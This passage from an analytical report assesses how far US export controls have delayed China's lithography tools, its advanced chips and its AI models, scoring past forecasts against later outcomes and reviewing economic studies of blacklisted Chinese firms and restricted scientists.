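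The first Chinese immersion machines came from a different company. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed firm had started making them. Reuters identified it as Shanghai Aishengna, which had absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. "Mass production" overstates the output, since Aishengna plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies about 130 in a typical year. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that Aishengna has already delivered the first five. Chipmakers will use them for testing, many key parts come from Japan, and nobody has published how many wafers an hour they process. SMIC has been testing an earlier Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025. The Financial Times compared that machine to one ASML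 released in 2008.

China's own plans give a rough idea of how it would have progressed without export controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists the targets of Made in China 2025, an industrial policy from 2015, which include domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. The immersion machines arrived about a year and a half late. Such plans are usually ambitious, so China would probably have been somewhat late even without the controls. If so, the controls delayed this step by at most a year and a half, and possibly not at all.

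The EUV programme is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters described a prototype, completed early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Huawei coordinates the work, which involves more than 3,000 researchers. Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, leads one of the teams developing a light source. SiCarrier, another toolmaker linked to Huawei, has hired aggressively from foreign competitors, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* Recruits like these save a programme some of the years that ASML spent finding out what didn't work.

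Chinese EUV light sources are still far weaker than the roughly 600-watt sources in ASML's production machines. A team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, and in October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the prototype is three to five years from mass production. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a machine can make a working chip years before it can make chips economically.

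Forecasters disagree mainly about that second step. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, start from ASML's history. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with EUV thirteen years later, in 2019. Adding thirteen years to the Chinese prototype's completion gives 2038. Low and colleagues suggest the late 2030s for large-scale commercial use of EUV, and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips. Chinese engineers could be faster because they know which design works, but China would have to replace the 5,100 suppliers that ASML relies on. Analysts at the bank UBS think China could make immersion machines in volume within two to five years but is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production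 in 2–5 Years* (2026).

Crowds of forecasters have also predicted when China will make its own lithography machines. Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) has a median forecast of November 2027 from 27 people. In November 2024, the crowd in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) gave a 37% chance that a Chinese machine able to process 140 wafers an hour would exist before 2026.

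### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Date | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts quoted by Patterson | Oct 2022 | Chipmakers set back "by generations" | TSMC is three generations ahead of SMIC, against one or two before | Wrong at 7 nm, plausible at the leading edge |
| Gregory Allen, CSIS | 2023 | SMIC, YMTC, SMEE and Biren "set back years" | SMIC has not matched TSMC's 5 nm; SMEE was already failing | Right for SMIC below 7 nm, unproved for the others |
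| Chinese reports cited by Fuller | 2023 | SMEE's 28 nm machine due by the end of the year | No factory has used it | Wrong |
| Metaculus crowd | Opened Mar 2023 | Domestic EUV machine, median November 2027 | One prototype, no chips | Open; depends on whether a prototype counts |
| RAND crowd | Nov 2024 | 37% chance of a fast immersion machine before 2026 | First small batch in 2026, speed unpublished | Apparently did not happen, which the crowd had thought more likely |
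| ASML's chief executive | Dec 2024 | China 10 to 15 years behind | Machine on test at SMIC resembles ASML's from 2008 | Holds for machines so far, not for chips |
| Chinese media, cited by Tom's Hardware | Mar 2025 | Huawei EUV trial production in 2025, mass production in 2026 | No confirmation and no chips | Wrong |
| Beijing's target, reported by Reuters | Dec 2025 | Chips from the EUV prototype by 2028 | None yet | Open |

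SMIC makes its chips on ASML's machines, so ASML's figure can be right about machines and wrong about chips. China can lag by fifteen years or more in lithography equipment while the chips it makes with imported equipment lag by about five. Some of the claims were also hard to disprove because they were vague. "Set back years" gives no deadline, and any loss of two years or more would confirm it.

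YMTC shows how hard it is to check such a claim. Before the 2022 controls, American suppliers provided about half of its factory equipment, and TrendForce reports that it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. This suggests some recovery, but it doesn't show how many months of production or development YMTC lost during the switch.

### Loose licensing

Fuller argues that the early estimates were wrong because Washington didn't enforce the rules as the analysts expected. The October 2022 rules were supposed to bar American equipment from Chinese factories making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, and from advanced memory factories. But a source close to the toolmakers told Fuller that the Commerce Department approved licences widely, with little regard to its own technical limits. Another source suggested that industry insiders had written some limits so that they applied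 to no machine on the market. Sales by the main American toolmakers fell for almost three quarters, then jumped in the third quarter of 2023. Fuller calls SMIC's chip for the Mate 60 a direct result of this policy.

That goes too far, since SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips before the rules came in, and *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes those chips to DUV machines that SMIC had stockpiled from ASML. But the licences probably helped SMIC make more of those chips. Multi-patterning replaces one EUV exposure with many extra rounds of etching and deposition (removing and adding thin layers of material), and American companies are among the main suppliers of the machines for both. Later figures also support Fuller on the scale of the sales. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, according to Low and colleagues. From 2022 to 2024, every large toolmaker more than doubled the share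 of its revenue from Chinese state-owned companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

If Fuller is right, the October 2022 predictions may have been reasonable forecasts of what the rules would do if Washington enforced them. An analyst who cites the Mate 60 to argue that equipment controls can't work is judging a policy that Washington only partly enforced.

### If SMIC had received EUV machines

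Chris Miller claims the largest delay for SMIC, arguing in AI Frontiers that with EUV machines it would probably have become second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. To get there, SMIC would have needed a steady supply of the machines, the skill to use them and customers for the chips.

China had the money for the machines. The government added $35 billion to its main chip fund in 2019, and a hundred EUV machines would have cost a little over $10 billion. It is less certain that SMIC could have used them well, since Samsung has EUV machines and SemiAnalysis still judged its yields poor in 2023. Samsung's poor yields also make Miller's claim more plausible, because SMIC would have had to beat Samsung to come second.

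Customers are the weakest part of the case. Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first process to use EUV, and Chinese AI companies bought Nvidia chips, most of which TSMC also made. Without any controls, neither would have had much commercial reason to move to a less experienced foundry. SMIC gained Huawei's advanced orders because the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. Miller's outcome is therefore most plausible if Washington had still blacklisted Huawei but let SMIC buy EUV machines. SMIC would still have depended on American companies for other equipment. Fuller reports that the Commerce Department believed American firms monopolised eleven kinds of machine that an advanced factory can't do without. The October 2022 rules covered many of them.

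Without any controls, SMIC would probably have reached 5 nm years earlier than it will now. Whether it would also have made more AI chips than Samsung or Intel depends on whether Beijing would have pushed Chinese buyers towards SMIC, as it has since the controls began.

### Whether the controls speeded self-reliance

Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build an industry it would otherwise have built later or not at all. Sales of Chinese chipmaking tools are the best evidence for this. By the Chinese industry association's count, domestic toolmakers accounted for 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share passed 40% in etching and deposition but reached only 18% in lithography. Naura, the largest of them, is now the world's fifth-biggest maker of chip equipment. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting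 the China Challenge* reports that Huawei's Pura 70 phones contain 33 components from China and only five from elsewhere.

Chinese factories used to buy American, Japanese and Dutch machines because they were better, which left local toolmakers with few customers and little feedback. The controls removed some of that competition. Fuller found that foreign toolmakers worried about this, although they wanted to sell to China and so had a reason to stress it.

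Beijing, however, wanted self-reliance in chipmaking well before the October 2022 rules. Allen traces the urgency to April 2018, when American sanctions nearly bankrupted ZTE, a telecommunications company. One senior American official told CSIS that, on a scale of one to ten, "China was already an eleven" before the 2022 rules. Purchases support this view. Chinese suppliers' share of the deposition equipment bought by domestic foundries rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, a period almost entirely before the rules. But the ZTE sanctions were also American export controls. An analyst whose counterfactual removes only the 2022 rules will find that they added little to the drive for self-reliance, and will credit export controls with much more of it if the counterfactual also removes the ZTE sanctions.

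Self-reliance and delay can also happen together. The controls probably let China make ordinary chips on its own machines sooner, but delayed its ability to make 5 nm chips. China's advanced chips still depend on ASML's machines. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would stop foreign engineers from servicing the immersion machines already installed at SMIC and four other Chinese companies. Chinese factories are preparing by using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

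## Forecasts that chip controls would slow Chinese AI models

Forecasts about Chinese AI models are harder to score than forecasts about chips, because most gave only a lag and few named a capability and a date. An analyst can still compare each forecast with the lag that evaluators later measured, but that comparison shows how well the forecaster judged China's progress, not how much the controls slowed it.

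### Forecasts from 2022 to 2025

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, nearly two months after the October chip controls, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead, as Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* At a steady three-year lag, China would have first matched ChatGPT in late 2025. Instead, DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, roughly matched an American model from April 2025. Epoch AI has measured no lag longer than 14 months since 2023.

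By 2025 the estimates were much shorter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* reported that most experts its author spoke to put China at most six to nine months behind, "if at all". Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at RAND, supported the controls but predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They did on some tests, such as competition mathematics, but not on general ability. CAISI found in its November tests that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones, and DeepSeek's V3.2 trailed by seven and a half months on Epoch AI's index.

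The most detailed forecast of that year was the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, in which China trails by three to six months through 2028. The group estimated that China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, against 75% for the United States, and expected both shares to hold through 2027. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute used earlier, that fivefold gap would mean a lag of more than 13 months. But the group also expected Beijing to start pooling chips in 2026, eventually giving one national project 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20% for the leading American company. That ratio of 1.5 to 2 converts to a lag of 3.4 to 5.8 months, close to the forecast.

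China's share of compute has held up. ChinaTalk counted about an eighth of the total as belonging to Chinese firms in early 2026. The pooling has not happened, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still train competing models. The measured lag was about eight months in early 2026 and four to six months for Kimi K3 in July, so the forecast has been slightly too short or about right, partly for the wrong reason. The group also argued that new methods leak quickly between laboratories, and those leaks have probably had some of the effect it expected from pooling.

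The same post, unlike the other forecasts, gives enough information to estimate a delay. The group tentatively estimated that compute cost Chinese companies 60% more than it would have without sanctions. If the companies would have spent the same amount without sanctions, they would have had 1.6 times as much compute. That implies a delay of about four months, close to the 4.5 months estimated from chip counts. The spending assumption is doubtful, because companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips freely, and the delay would then be longer.

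### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, changed opinion more than any forecast did. A week after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, its app had passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day, according to CSIS. Much of the alarm was about a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, at $2 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. CSIS rated R1 roughly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024 and thought its low cost was in line with long-standing trends. People were surprised because a Chinese laboratory had achieved it.

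R1 is poor evidence that chip controls don't work, because the controls had barely affected DeepSeek. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022, before the first rule. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule let Nvidia sell. The AI Futures Project therefore expected such successes to become rarer once the tighter rules took effect.

R1 is equally poor evidence that the controls worked. Nobody knows when DeepSeek would have finished it with unrestricted chips. But if DeepSeek had to see OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, before it could build its own, the controls delayed R1 by at most about four months.

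Opinion then swung back. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, from July 2026, the staff writer Aqib Zakaria said Americans had come to believe they were pulling further ahead, until GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 shattered "that illusion". The day after K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pronounced the lead gone. Its main evidence was Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, where K3 came first in front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had toppled the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

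In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi disagreed and put K3 about six months behind. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The post also lists ten Chinese and American releases between R1 and K3 that could have set off a similar panic, and explains why the alarm keeps recurring. The lag grows between Chinese releases and shrinks with each new one, so even a lag that was the same at every release would produce repeated headlines about China catching up.

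Kimi K3 is a difficult test of the controls because Moonshot may have trained it on banned chips. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. If Kratsios is right, K3 shows what a Chinese laboratory can do with chips the rules were meant to withhold, but little about the effect of controls that Washington enforces. If he is wrong, Moonshot kept up with less computing power. Either way, K3 does not show what Moonshot would have built with unlimited chips.

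tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. The measured lag reflects both parts together. The authors care about what would happen if American companies slowed down, but their division also helps with the controls, which act mostly on one source in the second part.

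Comparing the lag before and after the controls would help, but there is almost no data from before them. The controls were introduced in October 2022, nearly two months before ChatGPT was released, so every modern Chinese chatbot has appeared under them.

### Experiments, users and agents

Heim expected parity but still supported the controls because he thought a shortage of chips limits a country's total output of AI before it limits its best model. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their leading models. A country with a tenth of the compute can therefore still train a competitive model, but it will be able to run fewer experiments, serve fewer users and deploy fewer AI *agents*, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

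The evidence on experiments is the least favourable to this view. Fewer experiments should mean slower improvement and a growing lag, but Chinese models were no further behind in mid-2026 than in 2023. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that Chinese researchers shifted after the 2022 controls towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models. Copying could be hiding the damage, because a laboratory that adopts a method someone else has tested skips the failed attempts. Assessments of K3 fit that explanation. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the quality of its initial training, the stage that depends most on compute, about eight months behind, while thezvi judged the later stages closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation (training on another model's outputs).

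The shortage most clearly affects companies' ability to serve users. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it lacked capacity. But the shortage limits the company's own service more than the spread of its models, since anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets a company like Moonshot gain influence even when it can't serve every user. The American coding company Cursor had already built one of its agents with the help of Kimi, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

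If two countries have equally good models that need the same compute per task, the one with six times the compute can run six times as many AI agents. Better efficiency narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The Chinese model K3 costs 40% less to use than Claude Opus 4.8, which it narrowly beat in Arena's text ranking. If the price difference reflected compute use, each Chinese chip would do 1.7 times as much work, and the sixfold advantage would shrink to 3.6-fold. But K3 also seems to use more text per task, which would widen the gap again. Nobody has counted the agents that either country runs.

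Heim also expected the controls to affect individual models eventually, as training runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would take about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, probably among China's largest AI data centres, runs the equivalent of about 32,000 B200s. Chinese companies have so far trained on foreign chips, in China or in rented data centres, so the limit that Huawei's chips would place on training hasn't yet been tested.

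### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The largest recent forecast, in Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), depends on US policy. In one scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 because Washington has tightened the controls, hindered smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, and disrupted distillation. In the other, Washington has not acted and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

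Stricter chip controls would not be enough for Anthropic's first scenario unless Chinese laboratories also lost much of what they gain from American models and methods. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. Without any copying, that ratio implies a lag of 20 months, well within Anthropic's range. In early 2026, however, the observed lag was eight months, which implied that copying and other catching up were reducing a tenfold compute advantage by a factor of about 3.8. If that reduction continued, an 11-fold advantage would mean a lag of only nine months.

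By November 2026 the U.S. government had acted on rented chips, and American companies had made distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described the change as sudden, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months. A nine-month lag would be one month longer than CAISI measured in the spring, but several months longer than most estimates for K3.

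Reports from inside Chinese companies were more specific. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to better defences against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

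A release that comes six months late can add as much as six months to a company's lag if American companies keep their pace. Adding the full six months to K3's lag of four to six months would put Moonshot 10 to 12 months behind. But another Chinese company could release a better model in the meantime, and Chinese companies are already adapting. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

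| Forecast | Claim | Measured later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts recalled by Chow, 2022 | US three or more years ahead | No lag above 14 months since 2023 | Much too long |
| Foundation for American Innovation, 2025 | China at most six to nine months behind | 7.5 months in December 2025 | About right |
| Heim, 2025 | Chinese models match American ones in 2025 | 7.5 months in December 2025 | Wrong overall, right on some tests |
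| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Three to six months through 2028 | About eight months in early 2026, four to six in July | Slightly short or about right so far |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months in 2028 with tighter controls, a few months without | – | Open |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Up to nine months | – | Open |

### Who makes the forecasts

Chip sellers gain when policymakers believe that China is close behind and that controls can't change this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds" behind, when Epoch AI's index put the lag at more than seven months. Huang also rejected the White House's account of K3 (Stan 2026, *White House*). Both statements suit a company that wants fewer restrictions, and the first understated China's lag.

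The officials who wrote the 2022 rule made the opposite mistake and overestimated its effect. They expected it to hold China to chips from 2017, but Nvidia soon found a legal way around it. A government that has just imposed a control has an incentive to believe it will work. Kratsios's account of K3 also protects the policy by blaming evasion. But official estimates aren't necessarily biased, since CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Epoch AI's.

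Anthropic's interest is harder to read. It competes with Chinese companies and was calling for tighter controls just before K3's release, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. To win that argument, it has to show both that the controls work and that China is dangerously close. *2028* accordingly calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's closeness to talent, loopholes and distillation. That position is compatible with any measured lag, because a long lag can be attributed to the controls and a short one to evasion.

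Estimates of a short delay also appeal to opponents of AI regulation. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, used Kimi K3 to argue for exports and against prior approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Chinese sources have reasons both to overstate and to understate China's progress. Moonshot published tests that put K3 about level with the frontier, but acknowledged in its announcement that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Experts quoted by the state newspaper Global Times said American restrictions would not halt China's progress (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). Chow's article, which credited new models from Moonshot and Alibaba with shrinking the lead from months to weeks, appeared in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. The November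 warnings of long delays came from people close to the companies, who might hope for relief from Washington or more chips from Beijing.

Forecasters with less money at stake were not always more accurate. Heim wrongly predicted parity, although that forecast did not help the case for the policy Heim was defending. Nvidia and the officials of 2022 both erred in the direction that suited their interests, but two cases are too few to justify adjusting other forecasts for the forecaster's interests.

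### Four positions and their predictions for 2027

People who look at the same record hold four different views of what the controls have done. One, held by Anthropic, is that they have worked. Anthropic claims that without them China would have had everything it needed to equal or surpass American AI. If so, the controls have delayed China by at least its whole lag behind the United States.

Others think the controls have failed. A commentator quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* argues that the controls rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability, and that K3 refutes it. In the commentator's view, a small, talented lab can make up for missing chips, though it may not be able to afford to serve its model.

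A third group thinks the controls have backfired by making China more efficient and self-reliant, as Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* suggests. *U.S. Technological Containment* reports that around major American policy events, the average Chinese project related to language models gained 0.143 more *forks* (copies that other programmers make to modify a project) a week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The paper presents this as an association, and more copying of open software doesn't show that Chinese models reached any capability sooner.

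Heim and Harithas of CSIS hold the fourth view, that the controls have not had time to work. They argue that China can still gather enough chips for today's training runs.

| Position | Prediction for 2027 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | The lag follows enforcement: about a year if Washington enforces the November 2026 rule, a few months if it doesn't | Strict enforcement and an unchanged lag |
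| Failed | The lag stays at roughly four to eight months whatever Washington does | A lag that grows after enforcement tightens |
| Backfired | The lag shrinks even under strict enforcement, and leading Chinese models train on Chinese chips | Chinese companies still queue for foreign chips, and their releases slip |
| No time to work | The lag starts to grow even if enforcement stays at its 2026 level | Chinese companies keep pace with the largest American training runs |

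The predictions for the first position assume that strict enforcement would double the compute ratio, as in Rhodium Group's scenario, and thereby add about six months to the current lag. The fourth position is the hardest to refute in 2027 because Harithas expected the shortage to matter only when a single model needs millions of chips, perhaps around 2030.

A longer lag in 2027 would also be ambiguous, since the rule on rented chips and the crackdown on distillation arrived together. Comparing companies would help separate their effects. If chips are the main constraint, the companies that rented most of their compute abroad should slow the most, while those with large stocks of chips in China should keep close to their old pace. If distillation mattered more, the companies that had relied most heavily on American models should slow the most, wherever their chips are.

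## Statistical studies of blacklisted companies and restricted scientists

Economists have compared restricted companies with unrestricted ones, mostly to study the Entity List. They usually use *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a similar unrestricted group from the change in the restricted group. The unrestricted group's change serves as an estimate of how the restricted group would have changed without the restriction.

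Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington blacklists some Chinese firms and leaves similar ones alone.

| Average patents per firm per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisted firms | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Similar firms, not blacklisted | 100 | 120 | +20 |

Annual patents per firm rose by 10 at the blacklisted firms and by 20 at the other firms. If the blacklisted firms would otherwise have matched the larger rise, the listing reduced their output by 10 patents a year each. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the listing did no harm, because their patents still rose.

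That "if" is the main assumption, known as *parallel trends*. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) lists two more. Firms must not change their behaviour before the restriction arrives, for example by stockpiling, and there must be unrestricted firms comparable to the restricted ones. Washington blacklists firms because they matter technologically, so they may already have been on a different path from other firms. Researchers try to deal with this by matching firms on size or past patents and checking that the two groups followed similar trends before the listing.

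The method also fails if the restriction affects the comparison group. In the example, suppose that nervous American suppliers also dropped the firms that weren't blacklisted, so each of those firms produced eight fewer patents. Without the listing, they would have reached 128, so the true loss to a blacklisted firm is 18, not ten. If they had instead gained eight patents each by taking over the blacklisted firms' business, they would have reached 112 without the listing, and the true loss would be two.

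Both kinds of spillover seem to occur. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that affected American suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, probably for fear that those customers would pass the goods on. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, found that patenting also fell at other Chinese firms in the same technology fields, by only slightly less than at the blacklisted firms. Firms in fields that build on the blacklisted firms' technology also patented less, while firms in fields that feed into it patented somewhat more.

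### Patents and research spending in China

The studies disagree even about whether blacklisting reduces innovation. Cao and colleagues found that it does, and *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang) found the same in the short run. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* and *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found the opposite. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no change in research spending. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied an older measure, a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses, and found a large increase.

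| Study | Firms and period | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms blacklisted in 2013–19 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Yu and colleagues | Chinese stock-market companies, 2010–17 | Innovation down in the short run |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Manufacturing and IT firms, 2015–22 | Research spending unchanged, total assets down |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Chinese stock-market companies, 2017–22 | Patents and research spending up |
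| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Chinese stock-market manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods under the 2007 rule | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure spending. Several studies use research *intensity*, which is research spending divided by the firm's assets or sales. A firm that spends 5 on research and has assets of 100 has an intensity of 5%. If its assets shrink to 80 and its research budget stays the same, its intensity rises by a quarter, to 6.25%. Hayakawa and Yang think shrinking assets explain the increases that earlier studies reported. If the study behind the 16.58% rise in the table also divided by assets, a 14% fall in assets would produce that rise with no change in research spending.

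Huawei, which was listed in 2019, increased its research spending by about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018 and by about 12% a year from 2018 to 2022. Spending still rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, and without the earlier growth rate for comparison, that rise could suggest that sanctions had spurred research. At the earlier rate, spending would have reached about 206 billion yuan in 2022. Few companies keep up 19% growth for long, so the shortfall is weak evidence at most that the listing slowed spending.

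The 2007 rule offers a better comparison group than most. The Commerce Department had planned to restrict 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review, so Liu and colleagues compared importers of the restricted goods with importers of the dropped ones. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

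However, the department did not choose the 18 categories at random. It judged goods mainly by their military usefulness, and also by how much the United States exported and whether buyers could get them elsewhere. The restricted goods were therefore more useful to the military, and Beijing may have been about to spend more on those fields anyway. If so, the rule would appear to have increased innovation more than it did.

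The decline that Cao and colleagues found came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors before they were blacklisted. The most innovative tenth of firms in each industry lost less than the others, and blacklisted firms began to work more with inventors in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The true loss may be larger than 9.9%, because the study matched each blacklisted firm with another in its own sector, and the blacklisting probably harmed some of those firms too.

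Albertson and colleagues studied the size of firms instead of their innovation. Compared with similar firms, blacklisted ones lost 58% of their revenue, 33% of their employees and 36% of their assets, but their solvency didn't change significantly. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data, which included at least three years of accounts after listing. This requirement excludes any firm that collapsed sooner, so the sample can't show that blacklisting rarely causes firms to fail. The data also don't show whether a firm moved work to a new affiliate. A sale like Huawei's sale of its Honor phone business would count as lost revenue even though Honor kept making phones.

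Most of these studies end by 2022 and provide little evidence about the chip controls that began that October. The method suits blacklists, which restrict only some firms, but the chip controls cover every Chinese AI laboratory and so leave no unrestricted group inside China for comparison.

### American suppliers

Restrictions can also slow the country that imposes them, which would shorten the rival's lag without speeding the rival up. Crosignani and colleagues found that when a Chinese customer joined a restricted list, its American supplier's share price fell 2.5% more than market movements would explain. The average loss in market value was $857 million, and the total was $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and they found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries within three years. The blacklisted firms found new Chinese suppliers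 and bought more from their existing non-American ones.

*Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026) used reported profits instead of share prices, which reflect what investors expect. Across 545 American firms from 2015 to 2023, it found no significant overall effect of the Huawei listing. Firms that stopped supplying Huawei did about as well as their peers, while firms that began supplying it after the listing earned a return on assets four to five percentage points higher. The paper covered one blacklisted company and the New York Fed study covered hundreds, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The finding about new suppliers matters more for estimating delay, because it shows that Huawei could still win American business after its listing.

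CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no damage to innovation at thirty leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. In the two years after the October 2022 rules, affected companies raised their research spending by 68%, compared with 27% for the others. This comparison assumes that both groups' spending would have grown at the same rate without the rules, which is almost certainly false. The rules targeted AI chips and the equipment for making them, so the affected companies were the ones that gained most from the AI boom, as the study notes. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, before that boom, both groups raised spending by about 30%.

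Commentators sometimes use the study to judge how controls affect rivals, a question it didn't address. Its thirty companies were sellers, and none was a Chinese target of the controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), for example, cites it while arguing that controls fail to hold competitors back.

### Restrictions on scientists

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, from November 2018 to February 2022. It led to investigations of many academics with Chinese ties. Research on its effects applies the method of the Entity List studies to scientists instead of firms. According to Cao and colleagues, the economist Philippe Aghion and others found that Chinese researchers with earlier American co-authors published less after the campaign began. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied more than 113,000 American scientists during related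 investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research. Those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with researchers from other countries.

The China Initiative therefore seems to have slowed both sides, and it may also have sent people to China. A study led by the sociologist Yu Xie found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after 2018, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic, better pay in China and a trend that was already rising could each explain some of the increase. Scientists who move take their knowledge with them, so the China Initiative may have sped up China's progress in this way.

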